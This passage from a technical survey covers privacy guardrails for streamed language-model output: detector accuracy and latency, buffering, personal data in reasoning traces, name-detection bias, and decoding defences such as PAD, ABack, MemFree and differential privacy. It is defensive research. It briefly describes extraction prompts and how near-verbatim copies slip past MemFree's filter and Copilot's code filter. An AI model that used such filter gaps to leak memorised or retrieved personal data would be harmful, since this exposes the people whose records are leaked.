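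Language model judges do worse than other detectors on some kinds of personal information, however. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a Qwen language model had the highest overall score but missed 22.3 per cent of people's names in text unlike the original test set. SpaCy missed 4.9 per cent, and Presidio found every social security number. An operator who replaced SpaCy and Presidio with Qwen would have lost some protection.

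A judge also has to process the text and generate a verdict. If a one-token verdict took 0.55 seconds, as GPT-4o's first token did in NVIDIA's test, chunks would have to be at least 28 tokens long to avoid stalls. A smaller judge on the operator's own hardware can be much faster, as SentGuard shows.

### Waiting for the words that follow

Privacy Filter uses later text, which conflicts with releasing each token immediately. OpenAI tested the filter on short texts in which a clue to the type of information came before the item ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), came after it, or was missing. The table shows the share of personal tokens the filter found.

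| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Private date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
| Password or key | 70.8% | 41.6% | 36.1% |
| Private name | 99.4% | 95.5% | 88.5% |

Suppose an answer begins "442 222 47571 is her home landline". If the guardrail checks the number as soon as it is complete, the filter lacks the context that "home landline" provides, and its chance of finding the number is closer to 32 per cent than to 57. Waiting for more text helps much less when such context comes before the number.

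In each layer, a token can draw on the 128 tokens before it and the 128 after it. Those tokens have already drawn on their own neighbours in the layer below, so across eight layers information can travel

8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens

A streaming system would have to wait for 1,024 more tokens, or about 20 seconds at 50 tokens a second, to be certain of the scores the filter would give with the complete answer. A 300-token answer would therefore not stream at all. The Viterbi step can make the filter's output depend on even later text.

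A shorter wait is usually better. In OpenAI's examples, the clue comes right after the number, so waiting for ten more tokens would often capture it and would take 200 milliseconds, compared with 2.56 seconds for 128 tokens. An operator can choose how many tokens to wait for by cutting off recorded answers at different points after each item and measuring how often the filter's result differs from its result on the full text.

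Clues can also come much earlier than the personal information they help identify. OpenAI tested the filter on conversations in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an account number and gives the number much later. The filter missed more of these numbers as the distance between the clue and the number grew. Each check should therefore include text that the user has already seen, although this filter makes limited use of distant clues.

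### A phone number split across two chunks

If the first chunk of an answer ends with "You can reach Maria on 412-555" and the second begins with "-0173 after six", a pattern for ten-digit numbers matches neither chunk. Checking the second chunk together with the end of the first finds the number, but by then the user may have seen six of the ten digits.

Both problems disappear if the guardrail holds back enough text. Let K be the greatest length, in tokens, of any identifier it must catch, and h the number of following tokens that the detector needs. After each check, the guardrail should keep back the last

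K − 1 + h tokens

and include them in the next check. An identifier that is still incomplete can have at most K − 1 tokens so far, so all of it is in the part held back. The extra h tokens cover an identifier that is complete but still lacks the context for a verdict.

The phone number 412-555-0173 has 12 characters, so even if every character were a separate token, K would be 12. In this example, h is zero because the pattern is simple, the chunks are 20 tokens long, and the phone number occupies tokens 15 to 26. After the first check, the guardrail releases tokens 1 to 9 and keeps the other 11. The second check covers tokens 10 to 40 and finds the full phone number. The guardrail masks it and releases the text up to token 29. Holding back 11 tokens delays the text by 220 milliseconds. With h = 10, for a classifier that needs some following context, the delay is 420 milliseconds.

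NVIDIA's 50-token overlap would also include the whole number in the second check, but with the default settings the first half would already be on the screen.

Email and web addresses can be very long, so a fixed K would either miss some or delay everything. The guardrail can instead hold text from the last space until the next one, which keeps maria.keller@example.com in one piece. This rule fails when the formatting is unusual. When OpenAI put extra spaces into identifiers, Privacy Filter found 63 per cent of the personal tokens, and it found 67 per cent when numbers were written as words ("four one two"). Such numbers also take up more tokens, so K has to be larger.

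### Personal information in reasoning traces

A reasoning model may repeat a user's personal details in its reasoning even if it leaves them out of the answer. In *Safer Reasoning Traces* (March 2026), Ahrend, Eder and colleagues measured how often models leak such details. They put an invented detail, such as an email address or credit card number, into a prompt and later asked the model for it, although it was not supposed to repeat such details. They tested six models on eleven types of information, with 100 trials for each combination, and counted a leak if the detail appeared in either the reasoning or the answer.

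The models leaked the detail in 52.3 per cent of trials when asked directly and in 86.3 per cent when asked to reason step by step. Llama 3.3 never revealed a credit card number when asked directly, but did so in 91 of 100 trials with reasoning. The step-by-step prompt also told the model to recall the earlier conversation and to state a final answer, so reasoning may not account for the whole increase. Every prompt asked for the detail, so the rates do not show how often models reveal one without being asked in ordinary use.

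In a second experiment, the researchers capped the length of the reasoning. Each percentage in the table comes from 90 trials.

| Model | No reasoning | 138 tokens | 345 tokens | 690 tokens | 1,035 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| Llama 3.3 | 26.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Mixtral | 73.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Qwen3 | 45.6% | 93.3% | 90.0% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
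| o3 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 14.4% | 48.9% | 56.7% |

For four of the five models, leaks increased when reasoning was switched on, then stayed roughly level as the reasoning limit rose. Only o3 leaked more at higher limits, which Ahrend and colleagues attribute to low limits cutting its responses short. Shortening the reasoning therefore does not reliably prevent leaks.

#### Four ways to catch the leaks

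The researchers then ran detectors on the step-by-step outputs. The lexical classifier was a simple statistical model based only on which words and word pairs occurred. Two language models served as judges. In the last column, card and social security numbers have a weight of 9, details such as phone numbers and dates of birth have a weight of 3, and names, sex, jobs and employers have a weight of 1.

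| Detector | Share of leaks caught | F1, equal weights | F1, weighted by risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 41% | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Lexical classifier | 32% | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| GLiNER2 | 56% | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| o4-mini as judge | 49% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Claude Opus as judge | 85% | 0.85 | 0.74 |

The rules caught every email address and card number but no names. They caught only about half of the phone numbers because they matched only those with a plus sign. The Opus judge caught the most leaks overall, but its risk-weighted score was only 0.26 on DeepSeek-R1, compared with nearly 1 on Llama.

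The study's figures for GLiNER2 are hard to reconcile. The summary gives 56 per cent, but the detailed results show it catching between 90 and 99 per cent of leaks for each model, averaged over the types of information. If the detailed results are right, GLiNER2 was the best detector by a wide margin and much cheaper than a judge. An operator should repeat the comparison before choosing between the two.

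#### Whether a hidden trace needs a check

If the user never sees the model's reasoning, a guardrail does not need to check it before the answer appears. Masking personal details in the reasoning could do harm, since the model may need an account number to look up the right account. The guardrail still needs to check the answer and any summary of the reasoning that the product displays.

But a hidden trace often ends up in logs, where support staff or an intruder can read it. Ahrend and colleagues count such later access as a leak. An operator who stores traces should check them before storage, and can use a slow judge because no one is waiting. If an agent sends part of its reasoning to an outside tool, for example as a web search, the operator has to check the text before it leaves the system.

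### Private people with public names

The name "James Brown" refers to a singer in "James Brown recorded it in 1965" but probably to a patient in "James Brown is coming in for his biopsy." A fixed list of names treats both sentences alike, a problem that a later section illustrates with ChatGPT's name filter. Privacy Filter tries to use context to tell private people from public ones, but OpenAI warns that the filter may mask public names when the context is ambiguous. Because the name comes first in both sentences, a streaming system has to hold it back until later words show which man it refers to.

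Correctly identifying a person is not enough to determine whether information about them is private, since even a famous singer's biopsy is private. OpenAI has trained an internal version of the filter with separate labels for public and private information of the same type, such as a head of state's official residence and a private home. Whether a true statement about a public figure may go to a particular reader still depends on contextual integrity, which cannot be determined from a span's label.

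### Harmless facts that identify someone together

An answer can identify a person without naming anyone. In *Behind the Mask*, Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) describe how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, a governor of Massachusetts, in a dataset without names by comparing it with a public list of voters. Six voters in Cambridge, where Weld lived, shared his date of birth. Three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his postcode.

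The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for text. If N people live in a place and the shares p_1, p_2 and so on fit each fact, then

expected number of matches = N × p_1 × p_2 × ...

provided that the facts are independent. Suppose an answer mentions a vet in a town of 30,000. If one resident in 3,000 is a vet, about ten people fit. If half of the vets are women, "she" leaves five. If one person in 50 has twins, mentioning her twins brings the expected number down to 0.1, so a woman who fits is very likely the only one.

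A detector that labels spans one at a time would let through "vet", "she" and "twins", but masking every job title would ruin many harmless answers. *RedactionBench* (2026) therefore separates details that a system must always remove from those that depend on context. Privacy Filter scored 0.58 on the benchmark's combined measure, and the best group, frontier models working with tools, averaged 0.71.

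During streaming, a guardrail would need to track the facts already shown and block the one that would make the person identifiable. It rarely has reliable figures for the share of people each fact fits, so in practice a language model has to guess. The guardrail also has no way to determine what the reader already knows, and a neighbour might be able to identify the person from "the vet" alone.

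### Whose names detectors miss

Mansfield and colleagues put first names into 32 sentences from customer service chats and ran three detectors on them. In one comparison of similarly common names, Google's service missed 51.2 per cent of those associated with Asian and Pacific Islander Americans and 18.6 per cent of those associated with white Americans. Amazon's missed 38.2 and 25.3 per cent. Presidio's rates, 29.2 and 25.8 per cent, did not differ significantly. With the full names of members of Congress, Google's rates fell to 12.1 and 6.7 per cent, so a surname helps a great deal but does not eliminate the difference.

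Xiao, Pollard and colleagues (*In the Name of Fairness*, 2023) found similar gaps in most of the nine tools they tested on hospital notes. On average, the tools recognised rare white American names better than more common Asian American ones. Names with another meaning in English, such as "An" and "Cleveland", were the hardest to recognise. But differences between racial groups remained when the researchers compared only these names.

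Large language models also have trouble recognising personal names that resemble the names of other things. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of something else, such as a place, a company or a mineral. GPT-5 recognised 97 per cent of common American first names, 72 per cent of these ambiguous names and only 12 per cent of those that resembled minerals. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer.

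Users can accidentally make a model more likely to miss ambiguous names. Pham and colleagues tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations without personal details. When the user's text included a request to keep an unusual word unchanged, the share of summaries that leaked an ambiguous name rose from 3.9 to 18.2 per cent. A judge that reads the user's request along with the answer could make the same mistake.

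Training on more varied names helps detectors find more names and narrows the gaps between groups. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned spaCy on clinical notes filled with names from all the groups in their study, and the share of names it found rose from 62 to 95 per cent. They measured the gap between groups as the average distance between each group's detection rate and the overall rate. The gap for name popularity fell from 2.5 to 0.5 percentage points, but the gap for race fell only from 2.7 to 2.4. The race gap fell more for a second tool, NeuroNER, from 4.4 to 1.9 points. Training spaCy on the same kind of notes with only popular names widened the popularity gap to 12.7 points.

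Instructions can also help a language model recognise names. When Pham and colleagues added a warning about unusual names and one example to the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised 95 per cent of the ambiguous names, up from 78 per cent. The example closely resembled the test sentences, so the gain in ordinary use would probably be smaller.

When the operator already knows whom an answer concerns, the guardrail can search for that person's name directly, as Yashwant and colleagues' software does for job applicants. This works even if a model would not recognise the name as a name. But the software also searches for each part of the name separately and ignores capitalisation, so for a patient called An Dizon, it would mask every "an" in the text. Requiring a capital letter would prevent most of these errors, but "An" at the start of a sentence would still be masked.

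## Steering generation away from personal information

Masking a phone number leaves a gap in the text. An operator can instead intervene during generation so that the model writes a different sentence. The software can change the probabilities of the next token, delete the last few words and have the model rewrite them, or restrict the choice of tokens so that a mathematical guarantee holds for the whole answer. Much of the research on these methods concerns *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system finds documents relevant to the user's request and adds them to the prompt.

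### Adding noise to the logits

Suppose a medical assistant draws on records of past consultations, and a user asks about a curved spine and tells the assistant to repeat its source material. An unprotected model may then copy a stranger's medical history word for word. Wang, Huang and colleagues (*Privacy-Aware Decoding*, 2026) add random noise to the logits to disrupt such copying. Their method, PAD, repeats the same steps at every token.

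First, the software treats all the logits as one long vector s and shrinks it if its length exceeds a limit C:

clipped s = s × min(1, C / ‖s‖)

After this clipping, replacing one retrieved document with another can change the vector by at most 2C. The privacy accounting depends on this limit.

Next, the software estimates the risk from how sure the model is. If the top token's probability and its lead over the runner-up both exceed set thresholds, the token counts as low-risk and gets minimal noise. Otherwise PAD computes a risk score from the lead m, measured in logits:

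r = max(0.4, 1 / (1 + ln(1 + m)))

A tie gives a score of 1, a lead of 1 gives 0.59, and any lead above about 3.5 gives the minimum of 0.4. The score then helps to set σ, the standard deviation of the noise:

σ = 3 × σ_base × r × (0.7 + 0.3 × H + 0.2 / (1 + 0.1 × t) + 0.3 × (1 − p_max))

Here σ_base is the basic noise level, H measures from 0 to 1 how evenly the model spreads probability over the vocabulary, t is the token's position and p_max is the top token's probability. Early tokens get more noise because a leak at the start influences everything that follows. For the tenth token, with a lead of 1, H = 0.2 and p_max = 0.5, σ is about 1.8 times the basic level.

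Finally, the software adds a separate random number to every logit and picks the next token from the result. If σ is 1, a token whose logit is 1 higher than another token's ends up with the lower logit about 24 per cent of the time.

Wang and colleagues concentrate the noise on uncertain tokens because earlier work found that models leak more when their predictions are uncertain. That assumption is questionable for retrieved documents, since a model copying a phone number from its prompt often predicts each digit with near certainty, and PAD adds the least noise to such predictions.

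#### Results on three datasets

The researchers tested PAD on two collections of medical consultations, HealthCareMagic and iCliniq, and on emails from the energy company Enron. For each dataset, they sent 250 requests designed to extract the retrieved text. The table shows how often the answers repeated that text word for word.

| Dataset and model | No defence | Same noise for every token | PAD | Reduction with PAD |
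|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCareMagic, Pythia | 264 | 135 | 127 | 52% |
| HealthCareMagic, Llama 2 | 235 | 172 | 168 | 29% |
| iCliniq, Pythia | 152 | 119 | 109 | 28% |
| iCliniq, Llama 2 | 305 | 158 | 145 | 52% |
| Enron, Pythia | 120 | 116 | 115 | 4% |
| Enron, Llama 2 | 253 | 165 | 157 | 38% |

Wang and colleagues describe these figures as numbers of prompts, but three of them exceed 250, so they must count something else, perhaps repeated passages. The relative changes are still informative. PAD reduced copying in every case, but at least 47 per cent of it remained. Uniform noise did almost as well, so the elaborate risk estimate contributes little.

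More noise gives more protection. With Llama 2, raising the multiplier from 1 to 10 cut the repetitions from 227 to 68. The researchers measured quality by *perplexity*, which is lower when text is more predictable to a language model. Perplexity improved from 11.25 to 8.23 as the multiplier rose to 5, then worsened to 10.50. At the strictest privacy settings, the output was unusable.

Perplexity measures fluency, and a fluent answer can be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, PAD's output avoids copying a patient's account of alopecia areata but wrongly describes this autoimmune disease as "not a disease". Noise can also change a dose as easily as a name. Wang and colleagues did not test medical accuracy. They also report no timings, although the method needs no second model and does not need to hold text back before showing it.

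#### What the privacy accounting covers

Wang and colleagues calculate a privacy loss for each answer, using a variant of differential privacy in which the losses of successive tokens add up. Each protected token costs

2 × α × C² / σ²

where α is a parameter of the accounting, which they set to 10. Tokens that pass as low-risk have no guarantee at all. The noise level and the choice of protected tokens also depend on the private documents themselves. As the researchers acknowledge, the total therefore describes the noise that PAD happened to add and is not a worst-case limit. The average loss per token fell by 22 to 34 per cent as answers grew from 100 to 256 tokens, but only because PAD protected a smaller share of the tokens.

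By the same formula, a strong guarantee, such as a privacy loss of 0.1 per token at α = 10, would require σ to be about 14 times C. Clipped logits cannot exceed C, so this much noise would overwhelm the differences between them and the text would be gibberish. PAD is therefore best judged by how much copying it prevents.

### Going back and rewriting

Noise affects every uncertain token, whether or not it relates to a person. *Adaptive Backtracking for Privacy Protection in Large Language Models* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ABack, a method that intervenes only when a private detail appears. ABack then *backtracks*, deleting the latest part of the text and generating again from an earlier point.

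In one example, a user asks a model to summarize the retrieved documents and then give advice on working in AI. One document describes a woman who is an AI developer. Before the model starts its answer, ABack uses a language model to list the personal details in the documents, including "AI developer".

During generation, the software compares each new token with the list. "AI" is harmless alone but matches the start of "AI developer", so the software lets the model generate five more tokens and searches the result for the full phrase. If the phrase is absent, as in "AI is a growing field", the model keeps those tokens and continues. Otherwise, ABack looks for an earlier point to return to.

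Deleting only the two words would leave "She is an", and the model would probably try to name her job again. ABack therefore looks for the point at which the text began to head towards the disclosure. It divides the 15 tokens before the leak into segments of five and assigns each segment one of four states:

- *neutral description*, which has nothing to do with private details
- *obfuscated privacy avoidance*, in which the text steers around them
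- *privacy-leakage tendency*, in which the text is leading up to one
- *disclosed*, in which the detail has appeared

(The paper's list of settings gives 5 for the window and 15 for the segments, but its other tests suggest the two figures are swapped.) Yao and colleagues call these labels "hidden states" because the software has to infer them from the text. They are different from the activations inside the model.

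The segment with the leak is "disclosed" by definition. ABack works backwards from there, asking a language model for the state of each earlier segment in the light of everything that came after it. To help with this judgement, the software compares the segment with typical examples of the first three states. It turns each text into a vector and calculates

p(state v) = exp(cos_v) / Σ_u exp(cos_u)

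where cos_v measures how closely the segment's vector matches the average vector for state v. If the three similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, the probabilities are 36, 32 and 32 per cent, so this calculation only nudges the model's judgement.

The return point is where the leakage tendency first appears, which in the example is the phrase "I'll summarize her situation". A language model rewrites the text from there to the end of the leak, producing "She works in the technology sector", and then normal generation resumes. The new sentence still gives a rough idea of her job, which could help identify her when combined with other facts.

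#### The PriGenQA test

Existing collections of questions and answers contained few personal details, so Yao and colleagues built PriGenQA. It has 3,000 medical and 2,000 investment questions. Each question contains about three personal details on average and has an answer tailored to them. They turned these into summaries of past cases, which the assistant could retrieve. They then sent the assistant 1,500 requests from a model they had trained to write requests that draw out the details. They measured answer quality separately on 500 ordinary questions.

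The table gives results for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. Quality is scored from 0 (an assistant without retrieved documents) to 1 (an unprotected assistant with them).

| Defence | Requests that revealed any detail | Requests that revealed everything in a record | Quality | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.4% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| General instruction to protect privacy | 74.1% | 69.9% | 0.96 | 0.61 |
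| Instruction listing the private details | 95.2% | 93.5% | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Masking the finished answer | 33.4% | 5.5% | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Removing details from the documents | 34.3% | 2.1% | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| ABack | 21.3% | 4.3% | 0.83 | 0.86 |

Telling the model exactly which details to withhold was nearly useless. ABack had the best combined score, which weights privacy and quality equally. Yao and colleagues report that it beat the next-best defence by up to 15 per cent, meaning 15 points on a 100-point scale. About 13 of those points come from better answers and only two or three from fewer leaks, so a hospital that cares more about privacy than style would see a smaller advantage.

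ABack also revealed everything in a record more often than removing the details beforehand did. With the 14-billion-parameter model, this happened for 8.6 per cent of requests with ABack and 2.1 per cent with prior removal. ABack misses any detail that is not on its list, and it looks for exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase such as "she builds neural networks for a living". Yao and colleagues acknowledge that reworded disclosures are a weakness.

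Searching for a return point improves the results. When the researchers instead asked a language model how far to go back, the combined score fell from 0.86 to 0.75.

#### Why backtracking needs a display buffer

If the product shows each token immediately, the user reads "She is an AI developer" before ABack replaces it. The product therefore has to hold back every token that ABack might still delete. This can be up to 21 tokens (a 15-token window, the matching token and five look-ahead tokens), or 420 milliseconds at 20 milliseconds per token.

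Yao and colleagues do not report how long the delays are, but the design allows a rough estimate. Listing the personal details delays the first token unless the operator does it when storing the documents. A backtrack requires a judgement on each of three segments, one after another, and then a rewrite. If each of these four steps takes half a second, the text stalls for two seconds. The stall could itself reveal information. If a user asks whether Maria Keller takes lithium and the answer stops for a moment after her name, the user may guess that the system is removing private details about her.

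### Blocking text from the training data

ABack needs a list of details to watch for, which an operator can make for a few retrieved documents but less easily for the billions of pages in a model's training data. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduced MemFree, an early method that avoids deciding which of those pages are private by blocking all copying. MemFree checks whether the next token would complete a ten-token sequence found in the training data. If so, it sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks another.

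Searching hundreds of gigabytes at every token would be far too slow, so MemFree stores the sequences in a *Bloom filter*, a compact data structure that always matches a stored sequence but occasionally matches one that isn't there. For an 800-gigabyte training set, a filter of all the ten-token sequences took up 40.5 gigabytes. Including only repeated sequences reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes. The smaller filter is less suitable for privacy because it would not contain a phone number that appeared only once.

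#### How near-copies escape

MemFree prevents exact copying of the sequences in its filter, but Ippolito and colleagues introduced it mainly to show that blocking exact copies achieves little. Suppose the model is copying a passage and the filter blocks the word "and". The next most likely token may be "&". No ten-token sequence that includes this "&" is in the filter, so the model can copy the next nine tokens before the filter blocks another. Changes in spelling, capital letters or spacing have the same effect. This requires no deliberate evasion, since the second most likely token is often a trivial variant of the most likely one.

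The researchers found the same problem in GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant with an optional filter against suggestions that match public code. When they gave it the start of a famous function with the variable names translated into French, Copilot completed the function from memory, also with French names, and the filter did not block it.

Changing one digit of a phone number prevents the leak, but a medical history with "&" in place of "and" reveals as much as the original. A phone number can also leak unchanged, because it may be shorter than ten tokens. If the model introduces the number with new wording, no ten-token sequence matches.

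Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much an exact-match test misses. They gave models the start of a training passage and added up the probabilities of continuations that differed from the original by only a few tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, 1.42 per cent of Wikipedia passages had at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of being reproduced word for word. Allowing small differences raised the share to 2.57 per cent. Some passages had no chance of an exact copy but more than an 85 per cent chance of a near-copy.

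As with the Pythia tests, few users would supply such prompts. Mireshghallah and Li also argue that passages that appear fewer than four times in the training data pose little risk. Their argument applies less well to an email signature repeated in hundreds of archived messages.

#### Staying close to a safe model

A newer method needs no list of forbidden text. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, run two models side by side. The "risky" model is the capable one that may have memorised copyrighted books, and the "safe" model is a small one trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each step, the software mixes their probabilities:

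p(v) ∝ p_safe(v)^w × p_risky(v)^(1−w)

The weight w is just large enough to keep the mixture within a permitted distance of the safe model. The distance is

D = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / p_safe(v))

and the software can save unused allowance for later tokens. The expected total over the answer never exceeds a budget K that the operator chooses. A near-copy uses up the budget much as an exact copy does, because the safe model finds both improbable.

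At settings that removed at least three quarters of the excess copying from novels, Anchored Decoding scored 0.53 for factual accuracy, compared with 0.37 for MemFree. It also added little delay. Anchored Decoding increased the time the 70-billion-parameter risky model took to produce its first token from 181 to 196 milliseconds, and slowed generation after that by a factor of about 1.1. With MemFree, the first token took 186 milliseconds, and there was no measurable slowdown after that.

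He et al. suggest using the method for sensitive personal attributes, but they tested it only on copyright. A budget small enough to protect a novel may still be large enough to let a phone number through. A safe model that was not trained on a particular ten-digit number gives it a probability of about one in ten billion, so generating it with certainty uses ln(10^10), or about 23 units of budget. An allowance of 0.5 units per token, within the range they tested, comes to 100 units over 200 tokens, which is enough for four phone numbers.

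### Differentially private generation

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the probabilities of the output, and this guarantee doesn't depend on recognising particular words. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes the general procedure. The system puts each private document into its own copy of the prompt and computes the next-token probabilities for every copy. A randomised step combines these probabilities to choose a single token, which the system adds to all the copies before repeating the process.

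Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, do the combining as follows:

z = z_pub + (1/B) × Σ clip(z_i − z_pub)

Here z_pub is the vector of logits without any private document, z_i is the vector with document i, and B is the number of documents. The clipping limits each difference to between −C and C, so no single document can shift a logit by more than C/B. The general knowledge of language in z_pub costs no privacy, and only what a document adds to it needs clipping. The ordinary randomness of sampling at temperature T then provides the protection. (The full method also excludes very unlikely tokens, using only the public logits to decide which.)

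The loss grows in proportion to the number of tokens N:

ρ = N × C² / (2 × B² × T²)

The standard conversion to the ε of differential privacy is

ε = ρ + 2 × √(ρ × ln(1/δ))

With eight documents, C = 0.5, T = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is about 3.5 after 100 tokens and 8.3 after 500. Ignoring δ, including one document could multiply the probability of an output by up to 32 after 100 tokens and about 4,100 after 500. To keep the same guarantee for a longer answer, the operator has to reduce C, which makes the text less like the private documents, or use more documents, which takes more computing.

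Vinod and colleagues generated artificial hospital discharge summaries and scored their similarity to real ones from 0 to 100. A small model with no private documents scored 68.6. With 31 documents per summary, it scored 75.0 at ε = 10 but only 69.2 at ε = 1, so the documents contributed almost nothing under strict privacy. With seven documents, it scored 72.0 at ε = 10 and 66.9 at ε = 1. Using seven documents requires running the model eight times for every token. An earlier method needed about eight times as much computing for similar quality.

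This approach suits questions about many people, such as what discharge summaries for pneumonia usually contain. It can't help an assistant write to Maria Keller's new doctor, because that letter has to depend on her record, and the guarantee is meant to prevent the output from depending on any one patient's record.

#### Protecting words within one document

Thareja, Nakov and colleagues (2025), in *DP-Fusion*, apply the idea to the sensitive words in a single document. A detector first tags these words and sorts them into groups, such as names and dates. For each new token, the model runs once on a version with all tagged words blanked out, and once for each group with only that group restored. The software mixes the two sets of probabilities for each group:

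mixture = λ × p_private + (1 − λ) × p_public

The method chooses the largest λ that keeps the mixture within a set distance of p_public, then averages the mixtures for all the groups and samples a token. Suppose "Maria" has a 1 per cent probability of being the next word in the blanked version and a 90 per cent probability when the model can read the names. The mixture for names then gives "Maria" a probability of about 4 per cent at the loosest setting in the main tests and about 2 per cent at the strictest.

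The privacy loss again grows with every token. For rewritten court cases of up to 900 tokens, ε ranged from 16 to 66, and even an ε of 16 allows probabilities to differ by a factor of almost nine million. The formal guarantee for a whole document is therefore weak, even if the guarantee for each token is strong. With m groups, each token needs m + 1 runs of the model. These can happen at the same time, so Thareja and colleagues expect about the same delay as for one run, but the operator needs enough computing power for all of them.

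#### Models fine-tuned on private records

Long answers are also a problem for models fine-tuned on private data. PMixED, an existing method, divides the records among several models and moves their predictions towards those of a public model. If the total privacy loss is fixed, the private records can influence each token less as the answer gets longer. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani, 2026) found that PMixED kept at most 56 per cent of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning after 100 tokens and 3 per cent after a million.

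One proposal is to train 128 versions of a model, each on a different half of the records, and have them vote on every token. If all the versions agree, which happened at about 83 per cent of positions, the token reveals nothing about which records any one version learned from, and the system adds no noise. Where they disagree, it adds noise in proportion to the disagreement. This kept 98 per cent of the accuracy gain at every length up to a million tokens. On GPT-2, a small and old model, each token took 29.7 milliseconds instead of 5.9, which is still much faster than people read.

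The guarantee is weaker than differential privacy. It limits how well an attacker can work out whether a record was in the training data, under an assumption about how the operator selected the records. In one test, Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made half the versions memorise a test string. At a strict setting, the output gave no detectable clue to whether the version in use had memorised the string, but the string appeared about half the time either way. If the string were a phone number, an attacker could still obtain it without being able to tell whose training data it came from.

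### Removing personal data beforehand

An alternative is to remove personal details from the documents before the model receives them. The operator can do this once, when storing the documents, and then stream answers without further delay. The model can't copy a detail it never received, although it may guess one from the context.

In the two direct comparisons, the more complicated methods won by very different margins. On PriGenQA, ABack's answers were much better than those from cleaned documents because the model could use a patient's age or occupation without stating it. In Thareja and colleagues' test on court cases, DP-Fusion did hardly any better than removal:

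| Version given to the model | Perplexity on the original | Correct guesses of a hidden detail |
|---|---|---|
| Full document | 1.03 | 62.7% |
| Tagged details removed | 1.46 | 27.7% |
| DP-Fusion, strictest setting | 1.46 | 26.0% |
| DP-Fusion, loosest setting | 1.43 | 29.3% |

The attacker chose among five candidates, so random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. When a language model compared the rewritten texts, it chose DP-Fusion over simple removal in 56 per cent of cases at the loosest setting and 45 per cent at the strictest. Thareja and colleagues expect a bigger advantage for documents with more sensitive words. For documents like these court cases, the small improvement hardly justifies several times as much computing.

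Of the methods Wang and colleagues compared with PAD, the closest to removal was having a language model summarise each document before use, keeping only what the question required. On HealthCareMagic with Pythia, summarising left 150 repetitions and PAD left 127. They did not compare PAD with removal itself.

Removal, ABack and DP-Fusion all depend on finding the personal details first. Presidio missed 3.9 per cent of the sensitive items in the court cases. If its errors were independent, it would have a 70 per cent chance of missing at least one item in a document with 30. PAD doesn't need a detector, so an operator could use it as a second layer, with some loss of accuracy.

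| Method | Personal details that can still get through | Extra computing | Text held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal beforehand | Those the detector missed | One check per document | None |
| PAD | Those the model copies with confidence | Very little | None |
| ABack | Unlisted or reworded ones | A list per document and several model calls per backtrack | About 21 tokens |
| MemFree | Near-copies and short identifiers | One lookup per token | None |
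| DP-Fusion | Those the detector missed | One extra run per group for every token | None |
| InvisibleInk | Those that many documents share | One extra run per document for every token | None |

Removal can also depend on the recipient. The hospital can remove Maria Keller's diagnosis from the documents used for the letter to her employer but keep it for the letter to her new doctor. ABack is more useful when the model needs a detail to work out the answer but shouldn't repeat it, for example when it uses a customer's income to recommend an investment. Cleaning the documents doesn't stop the model from outputting a phone number it memorised in training, so an operator worried about that still needs to check the output.

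## Reducing bias by choosing among candidate continuations

A stereotype has no fixed wording, so an operator can't block it with a list, as they can with phone numbers and diagnoses. Instead, the software can have the model write several continuations, score each one for bias and keep the least biased. This can work because a model can usually continue a text in many ways, some fairer than others. Unlike activation steering, which the next section covers, this method requires no access to the model's internal computation.

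### BiasFilter

*BiasFilter* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) chooses among candidate continuations several times during an answer. The model writes a stretch of text, or *segment*, for each candidate. A separate scorer then rates the candidates, and the software discards the worst and extends the rest.

#### Training the scorer

The scorer learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt. Cheng and colleagues wrote 3,000 statements about age, gender, race or religion, using templates such as "I don't like" followed by the name of a group. They turned each statement into two prompts, one for a continuation of the text and one for a conversational reply. Five language models each answered all 6,000 prompts, and GPT-4 rated the 30,000 answers for bias on a scale from 0 to 99.

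The lowest-rated and highest-rated answers to each prompt formed a pair. GPT-4 then rated both again, and the researchers kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least 15 points, which human annotators also checked. This left 4,195 pairs.

The scorer uses two versions of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters: the original, called π_ref, and a copy trained on the pairs, called π. Training minimises

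loss = −ln σ(β × (R_fair − R_biased))

Here R is ln(π / π_ref) for a whole answer, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the copy may move from the original. The loss falls as the copy, compared with the original, makes the fairer answer more likely and the biased one less likely. Comparing the two models' probabilities for a token therefore shows whether training encouraged or discouraged it.

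During generation, the score for the first K tokens of an answer y to a prompt x is

reward = Σ (1/k) × ln( π(y_k | x, y_1 ... y_(k−1)) / π_ref(y_k | x, y_1 ... y_(k−1)) )

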